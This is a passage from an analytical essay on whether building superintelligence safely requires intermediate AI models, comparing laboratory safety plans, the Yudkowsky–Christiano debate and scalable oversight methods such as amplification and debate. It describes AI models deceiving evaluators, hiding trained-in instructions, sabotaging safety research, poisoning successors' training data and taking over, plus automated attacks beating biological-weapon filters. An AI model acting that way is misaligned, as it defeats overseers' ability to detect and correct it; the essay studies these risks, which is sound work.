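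People could not study a new generation of models every 12 hours. Shah and colleagues accept that AI would then have to do much of the safety research and monitoring, so that preparation sped up along with development. Their plan could therefore cope with models that exist only briefly, if some were trustworthy enough to examine the others. Anthropic is also considering ways to slow the process down. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated in October 2026, it says that speed itself could become an important risk. By mid-January 2027, it plans to publish options for governments to target the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

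### Superintelligence as a problem for later

Google DeepMind's plan covers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but not superintelligence. Shah and colleagues think an overseer has enough advantages to supervise a moderately more capable system, even if the same methods would fail with a superintelligence. They leave aligning a superintelligence to what they call bootstrapping, in which AI systems that people have already aligned design their successors and align them better than people could.

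Google DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence. The first tries to train an aligned model, and the second uses monitoring and restricted access to prevent severe harm if that training fails. Shah and colleagues say that only an aligned model makes bootstrapping possible, because it would try its best to align the next one. The safeguards might stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm, but it could still do poor alignment research or sabotage the research in ways that people could not detect. Google DeepMind would therefore rely on the kind of automated researcher that Superalignment set out to build first. The main difference is that Shah and colleagues treat automation as a way to speed up alignment research rather than as the goal.

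They also assume that AI development will stay within its current paradigm, which they define broadly as learning and search, driven by more computing power, more data and better algorithms. If progress within it stalled, their plan would be much less relevant, but so would the dangers it addresses. If a new paradigm replaced it, they write, "we will need to fundamentally reconsider our approach."

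Sutskever is betting on a change that might be large enough to fall outside the current paradigm as Shah and colleagues define it. They do not expect AI systems to edit their own weights in the foreseeable future, and they leave the resulting risks to later research. According to unconfirmed rumours, SSI's model does roughly this. A better way of learning might still fit their broad definition of the paradigm. But they concede that even a new training technique within the paradigm could bring a sudden improvement, though they think this unlikely. If SSI succeeded, other companies might find that their experience with earlier models no longer applied, whether or not they wanted to move in steps.

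### Why Anthropic studies the largest models

Anthropic begins its case for intermediate models in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) by saying that large models differ in kind from small ones, with differences that include "sudden, unpredictable changes". Someone who studied only small models would miss whatever appears at larger sizes, though these differences also seem to count against gradual progress.

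The company gives four further reasons for working with the most capable models. The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. Researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the company expects that only experiments on large models could show this convincingly.

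Anthropic proposes training dangerous traits, such as deception, into models too weak to do much harm, then working out how these tendencies "vary with scale", so that it can see sudden dangers coming. This plan assumes gradual progress. A trend of this kind gives useful warning only if the next model is close enough to the ones already measured, and Anthropic does not say how close it must be.

None of this requires a company to release its models. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, then began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. In *The Checklist* (2024), a personal view of what a developer must achieve, stage by stage, for broadly superhuman AI to go well, Anthropic's Sam Bowman also thinks safety research depends on access to the most advanced technology. Anthropic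 acknowledges that research meant to make AI safer can speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It also warns that if alignment is practically impossible, everything might look fine until very powerful AI exists. In that case, a long record of well-behaved intermediate models would be misleading.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from 2025, describes a more explicit series of steps. In recursive oversight, researchers start with an imperfect measure of good work, R, such as human approval. They train AI assistants on R, then use those assistants to help people judge more accurately, which gives a better measure, R′. Assistants trained on R′ help to produce R″, and "ideally" the process continues. However, if the first assistants learned to exploit the errors in R, their help could make the next measure worse. Anthropic calls its recommendations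 a "tasting menu" of research ideas, so it is suggesting that people investigate recursive oversight, not committing to use it.

### The plans compared

| Plan | Where it assumes gradual progress | Largest step it tolerates | Jobs for intermediate models | Released or only trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment (2023) | The automated researcher would help to "iteratively align superintelligence" | Not stated | Subject of study, overseer and, above all, researcher | Only trained |
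| OpenAI's iterative deployment (2025) | The first AGI is "just one point along a series of systems" | Not stated | Subject of study, overseer, way for society to meet AI | Released by default, with exceptions for models that are too dangerous |
| Google DeepMind's approach (2025) | No "large discontinuous jumps" in general abilities while inputs grow gradually | No task goes from impossible to reliable in one jump, and surprises are rare and narrow | All four, with AI doing more of the research as progress speeds up | Only trained, though release helps to reveal abilities the company missed |
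| Anthropic's views and research ideas (2023 and 2025) | Researchers can measure how dangerous tendencies "vary with scale", and recursive oversight can "ideally" repeat | Not stated | Subject of study, overseer, researcher | Only trained, though Anthropic also learns from public use |

Only OpenAI's later plan depends on public release. Google DeepMind values release because users may discover an ability the company overlooked, but a laboratory could carry out most of the company's plan in private. These plans are therefore a stronger argument against having no intermediate models at all than against SSI's secrecy.

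Only Google DeepMind's plan limits the size of a step, and a developer can't be sure of staying within those limits before training the next model. The developer can extrapolate from earlier results, but can't check the extrapolation until the model exists.

### How developers use one model to judge the next

Anthropic's recent reports show how a company relies on its earlier models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) considers whether Claude Mythos Preview might have hidden harmful goals. Part of its answer is what the company calls a continuity argument. Earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, weren't good enough at concealment to hide consistent harmful goals throughout a vast amount of use, so Anthropic would expect to have seen warning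 signs if they had such goals. It saw none. It infers that its way of making models tends not to produce such goals, so Mythos Preview probably lacks them too.

Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been on their predecessors. The company had similar doubts about an experiment that tried to produce misaligned models. Small changes to Anthropic's normal training did not readily make models subtly or consistently misaligned, but the experiment used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Mythos Preview is much more capable. Anthropic also could not rule out that someone had corrupted the new model's training data, in which case the good behaviour of earlier models would be little evidence that the new one was safe.

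The continuity argument relies on public release because it needs a great many people to have used the earlier models without finding signs of hidden goals. A laboratory that kept its models to itself could make only a weaker version of the argument. Anthropic released Mythos Preview first to its own staff and then to a small group of customers, so it had less outside experience to use when it assessed the next models.

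By August Anthropic was also having trouble measuring its models. It had built an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than its Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE reports that the company considered this a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. However, Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, partly because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Every stepwise plan needs such measurements, because without them a developer can't know whether a step was small. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff were already using it heavily, including to write software and generate training data for AI. Model 2 may therefore help to shape its successors even though the public has never used it.

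Anthropic also compares a new model's behaviour with that of earlier models. In June 2026 it judged Mythos 5 to be roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. In July it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on an automated test of behaviour, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour on its automated test than an earlier model. A developer with only one model could not detect such a decline because it would have no earlier scores for comparison. But even with a long series of scores, a developer would not detect a fault that the test had missed in every model.

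AI systems carry out much of this testing. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios written by people. One AI model investigates the new model by playing its users, simulating the results of its actions and sometimes rewinding the conversation to try something else. Another model then scores the new model's behaviour on roughly 30 measures.

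An AI judge might be too lenient towards a model from its own family. Anthropic tested this by telling Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether they scored it higher. According to *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, but the effect was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. This is reassuring, but two models with similar training could still overlook the same fault without any favouritism.

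In the October roadmap, Anthropic reports that an automated system also tested the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The system's attacks beat the best ones from human testers in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic also wants to use AI to search the records of its own AI development for signs of sabotage. A direct project would need to do the same search, but would have to rely on people or on whatever older models it could get.

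Depending on intermediate models also creates new dangers. The April report analyses six main ways in which a misaligned model inside a company could raise the risk of later disasters. In two of them, the model might poison its successors' training data or plant hidden weaknesses in code to help them. In two others, it might do safety research badly on purpose. A project with no intermediate models would avoid these four dangers, but it would also have to do without the models' help.

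### What each plan would lose

Superalignment requires an intermediate model, because its automated researcher is one. Such a researcher may exist quite soon. According to Anthropic's roadmap, it is plausible that, as early as the beginning of 2027, the company's AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in some fields, including AI. A laboratory that jumped from such a system straight to superintelligence would have its automated researcher, if it could trust the system, but would lose the later systems in the chain, so the researcher would have to align something far more capable than itself in one step.

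Without deployed intermediate models, OpenAI's later plan would lose both the lessons from public use and the time for society to adapt. The company would face the situation it used to expect, in which, it says, developers can only rehearse with weaker systems. It could still run tests and train safeguards on today's models, but it already says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

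Without intermediate models, Google DeepMind would lose both the assumption that lets it put off the problem of superintelligence and the aligned systems that were supposed to solve that problem. It might keep part of its oversight method, in which two copies of the system under review show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Because they are copies, they can be as capable as that system. But Shah and colleagues do not claim that the method would work with a superintelligence.

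Without intermediate models, Anthropic would lose its trends, its continuity argument and any AI auditor close in ability to the system it had to examine. It could still try to read the final system's internal workings. In a 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic said this might show whether a model that passes even very hard tests is aligned or only playing along. This would be very difficult, it said, but other methods can hardly tell the difference. Researchers would have to develop that skill on today's models and then apply it to a superintelligence without having practised on anything in between.

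## The view that steps do not help at the last one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that intermediate models can't provide the most important test of a developer's alignment methods. However many of these models the developer builds, the methods will still be untested on the first system that could take over the world if it tried. He made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated it for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) is a shorter introduction to the same view.

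### The first critical try

Yudkowsky says that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". His reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Above some level of ability, an AI system that tries to take over the world will succeed. People can recover from a failure below that level but not from one above it.
2. Developers can therefore learn from failures only in systems below that level.
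3. A system above it will be in a new situation, because it will have a real chance to take over. It may also think in ways that weaker systems didn't.
4. Methods that worked below that level will probably fail above it.
5. Somebody will build a system above it, because a developer who stops at weak systems does nothing to stop the others.

If all five are true, someone will eventually rely on an untested method, and it will probably fail. Yudkowsky thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that people would find a solution within a hundred years if they could go back and try again each time an AI destroyed everything. He would also settle for a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

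Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The leader would therefore need an AI powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one, and he thinks any such AI would be dangerous itself. Paul Christiano disagrees in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the danger without any single decisive act, for instance by speeding up alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly.

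MIRI's essay argues that developers learn little from tests on weaker systems, just as nobody could learn whether a candidate for high office would abuse power by watching the candidate use power in a board game. An AI with no real chance of taking over is in the same position as the candidate, and even fairly dim people know to behave well until their chance comes. MIRI accepts that a good enough theory could predict from an AI's behavior in training what it would do with real power. But people could test the theory's most important prediction only once, by giving a superintelligence that power.

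*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* cites NASA's permanent loss of contact with its Viking 1 lander on Mars. Engineers could only guess where the antenna was pointing and send commands that never got through. They had designed the lander to accept corrections from Earth, but it could no longer receive them. The example also supports the other side. Viking 1 was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it landed safely and worked for six years because the engineers had learned enough on Earth to get most things right the first time. However, they did not have to worry about a lander that behaved well in tests because it detected that it was being tested.

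Christiano mainly objects that Yudkowsky treats two separate claims as one. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, standards they can't yet meet for understanding networks, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. He thinks they can make progress on all of these by ordinary trial and error. Alignment differs from other fields because companies can build valuable products without solving it, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

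Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so he doesn't quite hold the view that Christiano attributes to him. Their disagreement is about how likely that information is to be misleading.

The same disagreement came up in the online discussion of MIRI's essay. A defender of MIRI's view compared AI to a baby dragon that will one day be able to burn down its owners' city. Whether it grows up in a day or in a decade, what they learned from raising it has to work on the adult the first time. A critic replied that this shows only that there is some risk, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia even if nobody has tried it there. Without some particular reason to expect that methods will stop working, neither the dragon story nor the rest of the argument shows whether a superintelligence is more like the machine or the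 dragon.

### What might go wrong only at the end

*AGI Ruin* gives several such reasons. One concerns deception, by which Yudkowsky means an AI changing its behavior to look more aligned than it is. If deception emerges at a typical point among alignment problems as AI systems become more capable, about half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear in systems that could already deceive their makers. The figure of one half depends on this assumption about timing, which nobody has tested.

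Another reason is that some problems appear only when an AI has a real opportunity to do harm. For example, an AI can seriously consider killing its programmers and taking their place only when it could succeed. Researchers can give a weaker model a staged version of this chance and train it to refuse. Yudkowsky expects such training to produce local fixes that would almost certainly fail in a superintelligence with very different thoughts.

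He also expects many failures to appear at once. Evolution shaped humans to have as many surviving descendants as possible, and for most of human history their desires served that goal fairly well. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people invented many technologies, including contraception, and their desires stopped serving that goal. If AI abilities grow as suddenly, a developer could face many new failures with no time to deal with them one by one.

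A developer can try to produce problems in weak models that would otherwise appear only in later, more capable ones, as Anthropic proposes to do by training weak models to deceive. Yudkowsky says this helps only if the developer foresees every dangerous problem, produces each one in a weaker system, and finds solutions that still work on the superintelligence.

Christiano thinks the point about deception proves less than it seems to, because researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the problems it hides make no difference, since everyone dies anyway. If they succeed, they can see those problems and work on them too. This is a good reply as long as researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. A model that has stopped deceiving them may behave exactly like one that has become better at it, so they would need evidence besides behavior.

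Christiano also thinks evolution is a poor guide because nobody was directing it, and he prefers the comparison with animal breeding. He thinks that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human ability, though the process might break down far beyond that range. He also doesn't see why alignment would have to carry over from weak systems to strong ones all at once, since developers can keep training a system as it becomes more capable. But more training can only correct mistakes that someone notices and survives, so it would be much less useful once a system is capable enough that a single mistake would be irreversible.

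The critic of the dragon story proposed separating the level of ability at which AI systems start trying to take over from the level at which they would succeed. If they start trying long before they could succeed, researchers can catch them at it and test remedies. If they could succeed long before they start trying, people will have very capable AI systems that are not plotting against them and can help with the next ones. The worst case is that the two levels are close together, or that AI passes from one to the other so quickly that the distance between them doesn't matter.

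The little evidence in MIRI's essay suggests that deception starts early. The essay cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them hidden during tests and tried, incompetently, to work out when lying to its evaluators would help it get released. Later that year Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found similar behavior in OpenAI's o1-preview. MIRI worries that observers will decide the behavior is harmless because the first models to try it are bad at it. That is a real danger, but clumsy early attempts are also what a stepwise developer hopes to find, and it is harder to know what to conclude when the attempts stop.

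### Months or years with human-level AI

Several critics objected that the essay leaves out the possibility that AI systems will be about as good as human experts for months or years before any are vastly better. In that period, the public would have plenty of warning, researchers could study misalignment in systems they could still control, and the AI systems could do alignment research. One critic thought three years of this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

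Another critic estimated how much work the AI systems could do. The estimate assumed that they are well aligned, are better than top human experts at safety research, and can do three million years' worth of human work each year. If each copy works 50 times as fast as a person, that amounts to 60,000 copies. Assigning 20% of them to alignment would give the company 12,000 researchers, each doing about eight years of work in two months and 25 years in six. The critic rounded this to 10,000 people and warned that the uncertainty was very wide. The copies would have little computing power for experiments relative to the hours they worked, so theoretical research would benefit most.

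The other 80% of the copies, 48,000 of them, would be making AI more capable. By the same calculation, if alignment gets 25 years of research in six months, the work that makes alignment more urgent gets four times as much labour. The critic thought this would probably still be fine, unless progress was very fast or alignment was very hard.

A MIRI staff member who had worked on the essay replied that the estimate was circular because it started with AI systems already aligned well enough to try hard on work nobody can easily check. The critic granted that this might not happen, and estimated a roughly 40% chance that AI systems at this level would secretly work against their developers if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. By then the two were arguing about a different step, because if people can align AI researchers of roughly human ability, and those researchers can do the rest,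 the critical try comes earlier and involves a much less frightening system.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect any AI to be both safe and good enough to solve alignment. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review of their book, quotes the book's online supplement as saying that AIs able to solve alignment would be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive". Christiano expects AI to become useful for research more gradually, first by suggesting ideas and finding faults in them. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. But he says that going from AI with a large impact on the world to a world transformed beyond recognition will probably take years rather than decades, and might take months.

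It might also be hard to stop at the useful stage. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a future in which AI improves gradually and predictably until it can do research on its own, then jumps to superintelligence unless someone interrupts it. Up to that point, each intermediate model would have been a good guide to the next, so the developer would have good reason to expect the pattern to continue.

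### The wrong predecessors

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safer, expects a more extreme jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, however large they get. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like a brain does. If he is right, a developer could study every language model from GPT-2 onwards without studying an earlier version of the AI that becomes superintelligent.

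Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, is a fairly uniform structure of about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks a single learning method runs throughout it. The genome that specifies the brain is small and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. With this one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method that language models lack and nobody has found yet.

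Language models get most of their power from imitating human text, which quickly gives them a lot of human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time next to the language models of its day. But Byrnes thinks that any system able to reach human understanding this way could pass it with little further work. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the effort behind AlphaZero went into making it play as well as a skilled person, and its developers then needed hardly any more to take it far past the best human players.

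Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, estimates millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes expects this stage to last two years at most, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen within a single training run. He thinks one gaming graphics processor might be enough to run the final system, and even to train it. The developers would then have no need to sell early versions to pay for computers, and their engineers would have more important work than preparing a product. He therefore expects no deployment before superintelligence, and perhaps hardly any internal use.

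Critics usually object that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes replies that good ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, as with wheels on suitcases. He adds that researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple way to think about it. Other critics object that language models might reach superintelligence first. Byrnes answers that they will never even pass his test for real general intelligence, which includes founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. He doesn't argue for this prediction in the essay.

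Another objection is that new technologies usually work badly before they work well. Byrnes answers that slow progress would require something to hold a brain-like system below superintelligence even after it has begun to do impressive things, and he can't see what that would be. There may still be such an obstacle, since language model developers have run into many that nobody listed in advance. One researcher who replied to him gave a 3% chance that a small team with little computing power would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, and a 10% chance that some sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress would come before AI could fully automate AI research. Even the second, less dramatic case would be a serious problem for a developer who relies on each model to prepare for the next.

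How much a new kind of AI would undo also depends on how much it differs from earlier ones. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares AI designs to species on an evolutionary tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, the transformer from 2017, and models that reason at length before answering from 2024. A future design that branched off from the 2024 models would share most of their features, so most research on them might still apply. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to branch off much nearer the root of the tree.

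### Whether progress has been smooth

Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* why Yudkowsky and Christiano have disagreed for so long about the speed of progress. Gradual progress would leave time to test AI systems slightly below human level and to prepare governments, while sudden progress would give little warning. Yudkowsky's argument about the critical try doesn't depend on a sudden jump, but a jump would make it much stronger, because the last system people could safely study would be much less like the first one they couldn't.

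The best examples of sudden progress come from games. MIRI notes that within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professional Go players to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and was far better than any human after only three days. But a program can play millions of games of Go against itself, and the winner of each is clear at once. Very little research gives such quick and certain results, so these examples may exaggerate how fast a general system could improve.

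Progress in AI research has been steadier. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. These results fit Christiano's expectation that AI would spend some time as a useful but incomplete researcher.

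Soon afterwards, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark need not contradict the October report. New ideas may be getting harder to find, in which case the index could be rising steadily only because AI is doing more of the work. The rise might then not stay steady, since AI's share of the work could grow faster than the difficulty does.

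Other measurements from 2026 show less smooth progress. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview a bigger advance over its predecessor than earlier models had been over theirs, and with new models people suddenly found many times more software vulnerabilities. Both changes were far smaller than a jump from present models to superintelligence. Together with Google DeepMind's index, they suggest that general ability has mostly grown by manageable amounts, with sharper rises in particular skills.

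This is good evidence against the prediction that today's kind of AI will go from weak to overwhelming with nothing in between. It is much weaker evidence about Byrnes's prediction, because a laboratory's index of its language models would not reflect a new method until someone had made it work. It also does not show whether AI systems will behave differently once they have a real chance to take over, since they would reach that point even if their abilities rose steadily.

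### What this means for the direct route

Nothing in Yudkowsky's argument favours going directly to superintelligence. A direct project would face the same untested step as a stepwise one, and its staff would know less when they reached it. They would not have seen how deception changes as models improve or which remedies stop working at larger sizes. They would also be less able to judge where the dangerous level begins, so their first full-scale training run could be the critical try. A stepwise developer has a chance to notice the danger and stop, although *AGI Ruin* warns that stopping would do little good if a less careful competitor carried on.

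MIRI rejects both routes. It wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide until there is a scientific consensus that people can build one without being destroyed by it. It says the necessary research could take generations. If that research produced a sound theory, a developer might have good reason to skip intermediate models, but today's direct projects do not plan to wait that long.

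Byrnes's view is more favorable to the direct route, because he thinks we can learn little from language models about the system that finally matters, and a project that ignored them would therefore lose little. The system he describes also resembles the eager student that Sutskever hopes to build. Byrnes even sees some value in a group keeping its method secret. If it were far ahead, it could use its lead to test the new system in small increments, though he thinks this would gain months at best. Those increments would be intermediate models, used only internally, so the group would have to be willing to move in steps just when it was closest to its goal.

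He advises researchers to work out alignment methods and safe ways of testing while the new kind of AI still looks irrelevant. He expects that once this AI can help with alignment research, it could invent superintelligence more easily than it could make one safe. On this view, a direct project would need to finish most of its safety work before it had impressive results.

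## Does scalable oversight need a chain of trusted models?

A project that goes directly to superintelligence would have no slightly weaker AI system to help people judge the final one. How much that matters depends on the method of scalable oversight. Some methods build up to a strong overseer through many weaker ones, while others use a copy of the strong system itself. Researchers proposed the best-known methods of both kinds in 2018, when AI systems could barely hold a conversation.

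### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a way to train an AI system on questions too hard for any person to answer alone. Suppose a city wants to know which of two transit system designs is better. A person, H, breaks the question into smaller ones about costs, passengers and risks, gives each to a copy of the current model, X, and combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues call this team Amplify^H(X). They train X to give the team's answer directly, then repeat the process with the improved X.

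At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X learns to answer only the questions H can answer unaided. Once X can handle those, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer too. H and X together remain slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning to match them. If this works, the final model answers roughly as a very large team of people would, though it may reach its answers in a completely different way.

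Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. X learned each task almost as quickly as a model that learned from the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per task, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The experiments don't show that people can break up real questions. Christiano and colleagues expect that they can, because the breakdown doesn't have to be efficient. X can learn from ten copies of itself working together even if they do only 10% better than one.

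All the weaker overseers in this method are earlier states of X within a single training run, so nobody has to release them. But H relies on X's answers at every stage, so X has to be trustworthy throughout. If X slipped false answers into its work, it would corrupt the training of the next X. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a safeguard in which the person and the copies of the model also inspect the model whenever it changes. This overseer can't be much less capable than the model it inspects, because it includes that model.

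Amplification is harder to apply now than it looked in 2018, when X started untrained and gained all its abilities in training that H guided. Developers now start with a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. If that model were far more capable than people before amplification began, H would depend from the first round on answers from a system that nobody had checked. Amplification therefore needs abilities to grow gradually while someone oversees them, but it doesn't need a series of finished models.

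### Recursive reward modelling

A month later Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, and colleagues proposed a related method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018). The method starts by training an agent, A₁, on a person's own judgements. A₁ then helps the person judge a more capable agent, A₂, and in general agent Aₖ₋₁ helps train agent Aₖ. If the final agent's job is to write a fantasy novel, for example, the person can't read every draft. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing the book.

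The method assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues accept that this isn't always true. Judging a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as producing it, although an explanation of the answer may be easier to judge. Together, the assistants must also examine every aspect of the work, because the next agent could do anything with an aspect that nobody examined.

This is a full chain of overseers. As k increases, the person hands over more of the judging to agents they have come to trust. Leike and colleagues compare the argument for trusting the last agent to a proof by induction, where the first case is true and each case implies the next. The comparison holds only if errors don't build up along the chain, which they leave as an open question. The amplification experiments showed a mild form of this problem. The team was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty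 than X had been at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from X to produce one of its own.

Even here, the overseers don't have to be older models. Leike and colleagues think it may make more sense in practice to train all the agents together, and the agents could share parameters or be copies of one another. A good reason to train them together is that an agent can learn to exploit an overseer that has stopped learning, as happened with a reward model in Atari games. A trusted model from an earlier generation would have the same weakness if developers didn't keep training it.

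### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two copies of a model argue in front of a person. The copies, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The person decides which of them said the most useful true things, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Asked where the person should go on holiday, for example, Alice might suggest Alaska and Bob might suggest Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person doesn't need to hear every relevant fact, because each side gains by raising whatever most damages the other's case.

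Debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. If one debater were much more capable than the other, it might tell lies that the other couldn't expose, so Irving and colleagues use the same network for both sides. The judge can be far weaker than the debaters, so the method doesn't need a model in between. To save human time, developers can optionally train a weaker model to predict people's verdicts, and can test it by showing the same debates to the model and to people.

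The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replace the person with a program, H, whose running time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the length of the question, q. If both sides play perfectly, Alice wins when

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … with H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

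Here Alice makes the odd-numbered statements, Bob makes the even-numbered ones, and 1 means H sides with Alice. The theorem is that for every problem in a class called PSPACE, there is a program H for which perfect play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. H could solve very few of these problems by itself.

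For example, such a weak judge can settle a dispute over how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. Alice states the count for the whole range and for each half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and Alice divides it again. After about 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

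Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the program chose the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. This is encouraging, but the debaters' advantage over the judge was seeing the whole image, whereas a superintelligence would also reason better than its judge.

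### What the guarantee requires

The original theorem assumes perfect play, and an honest debater might need an impossibly long calculation to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that the honest side can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If a calculation has T steps, the honest side needs time roughly proportional to T log T. The number of human judgements does not depend on T, so a person could oversee the drafting of a very long contract by reading a few of its sentences.

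In return, the model has to write out its reasoning in a form that people could fully check given enough time. A superintelligence might not be able to do this for its best ideas. Irving and colleagues had already worried that sophisticated arguments would depend on concepts the judge can't understand, or on kinds of reasoning that people haven't discovered.

Writing everything out also takes a lot of effort. Debaters would avoid most of it by expanding only the disputed parts of an argument, but then a dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces so hard that nobody can find the false one. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Alice claims it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows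 Alice is wrong but can't tell which range to dispute, so Alice wins. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it came up in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice still breaks the question into pieces, but Bob only estimates how likely each piece is to be true. Alice then scores by picking a wrong estimate and saying whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten pieces is false and neither side knows which, Bob gives each piece a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't reliably find an estimate that is far off, so she gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

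The theorem about these debates has two parts. Against any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep Alice's average winnings low without using vastly more computing power, as long as each question breaks into only a few pieces. An honest Alice can win too, but only with an argument that is stable. If each piece has at most a probability ε of being wrong, a stable argument satisfies

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ · ε

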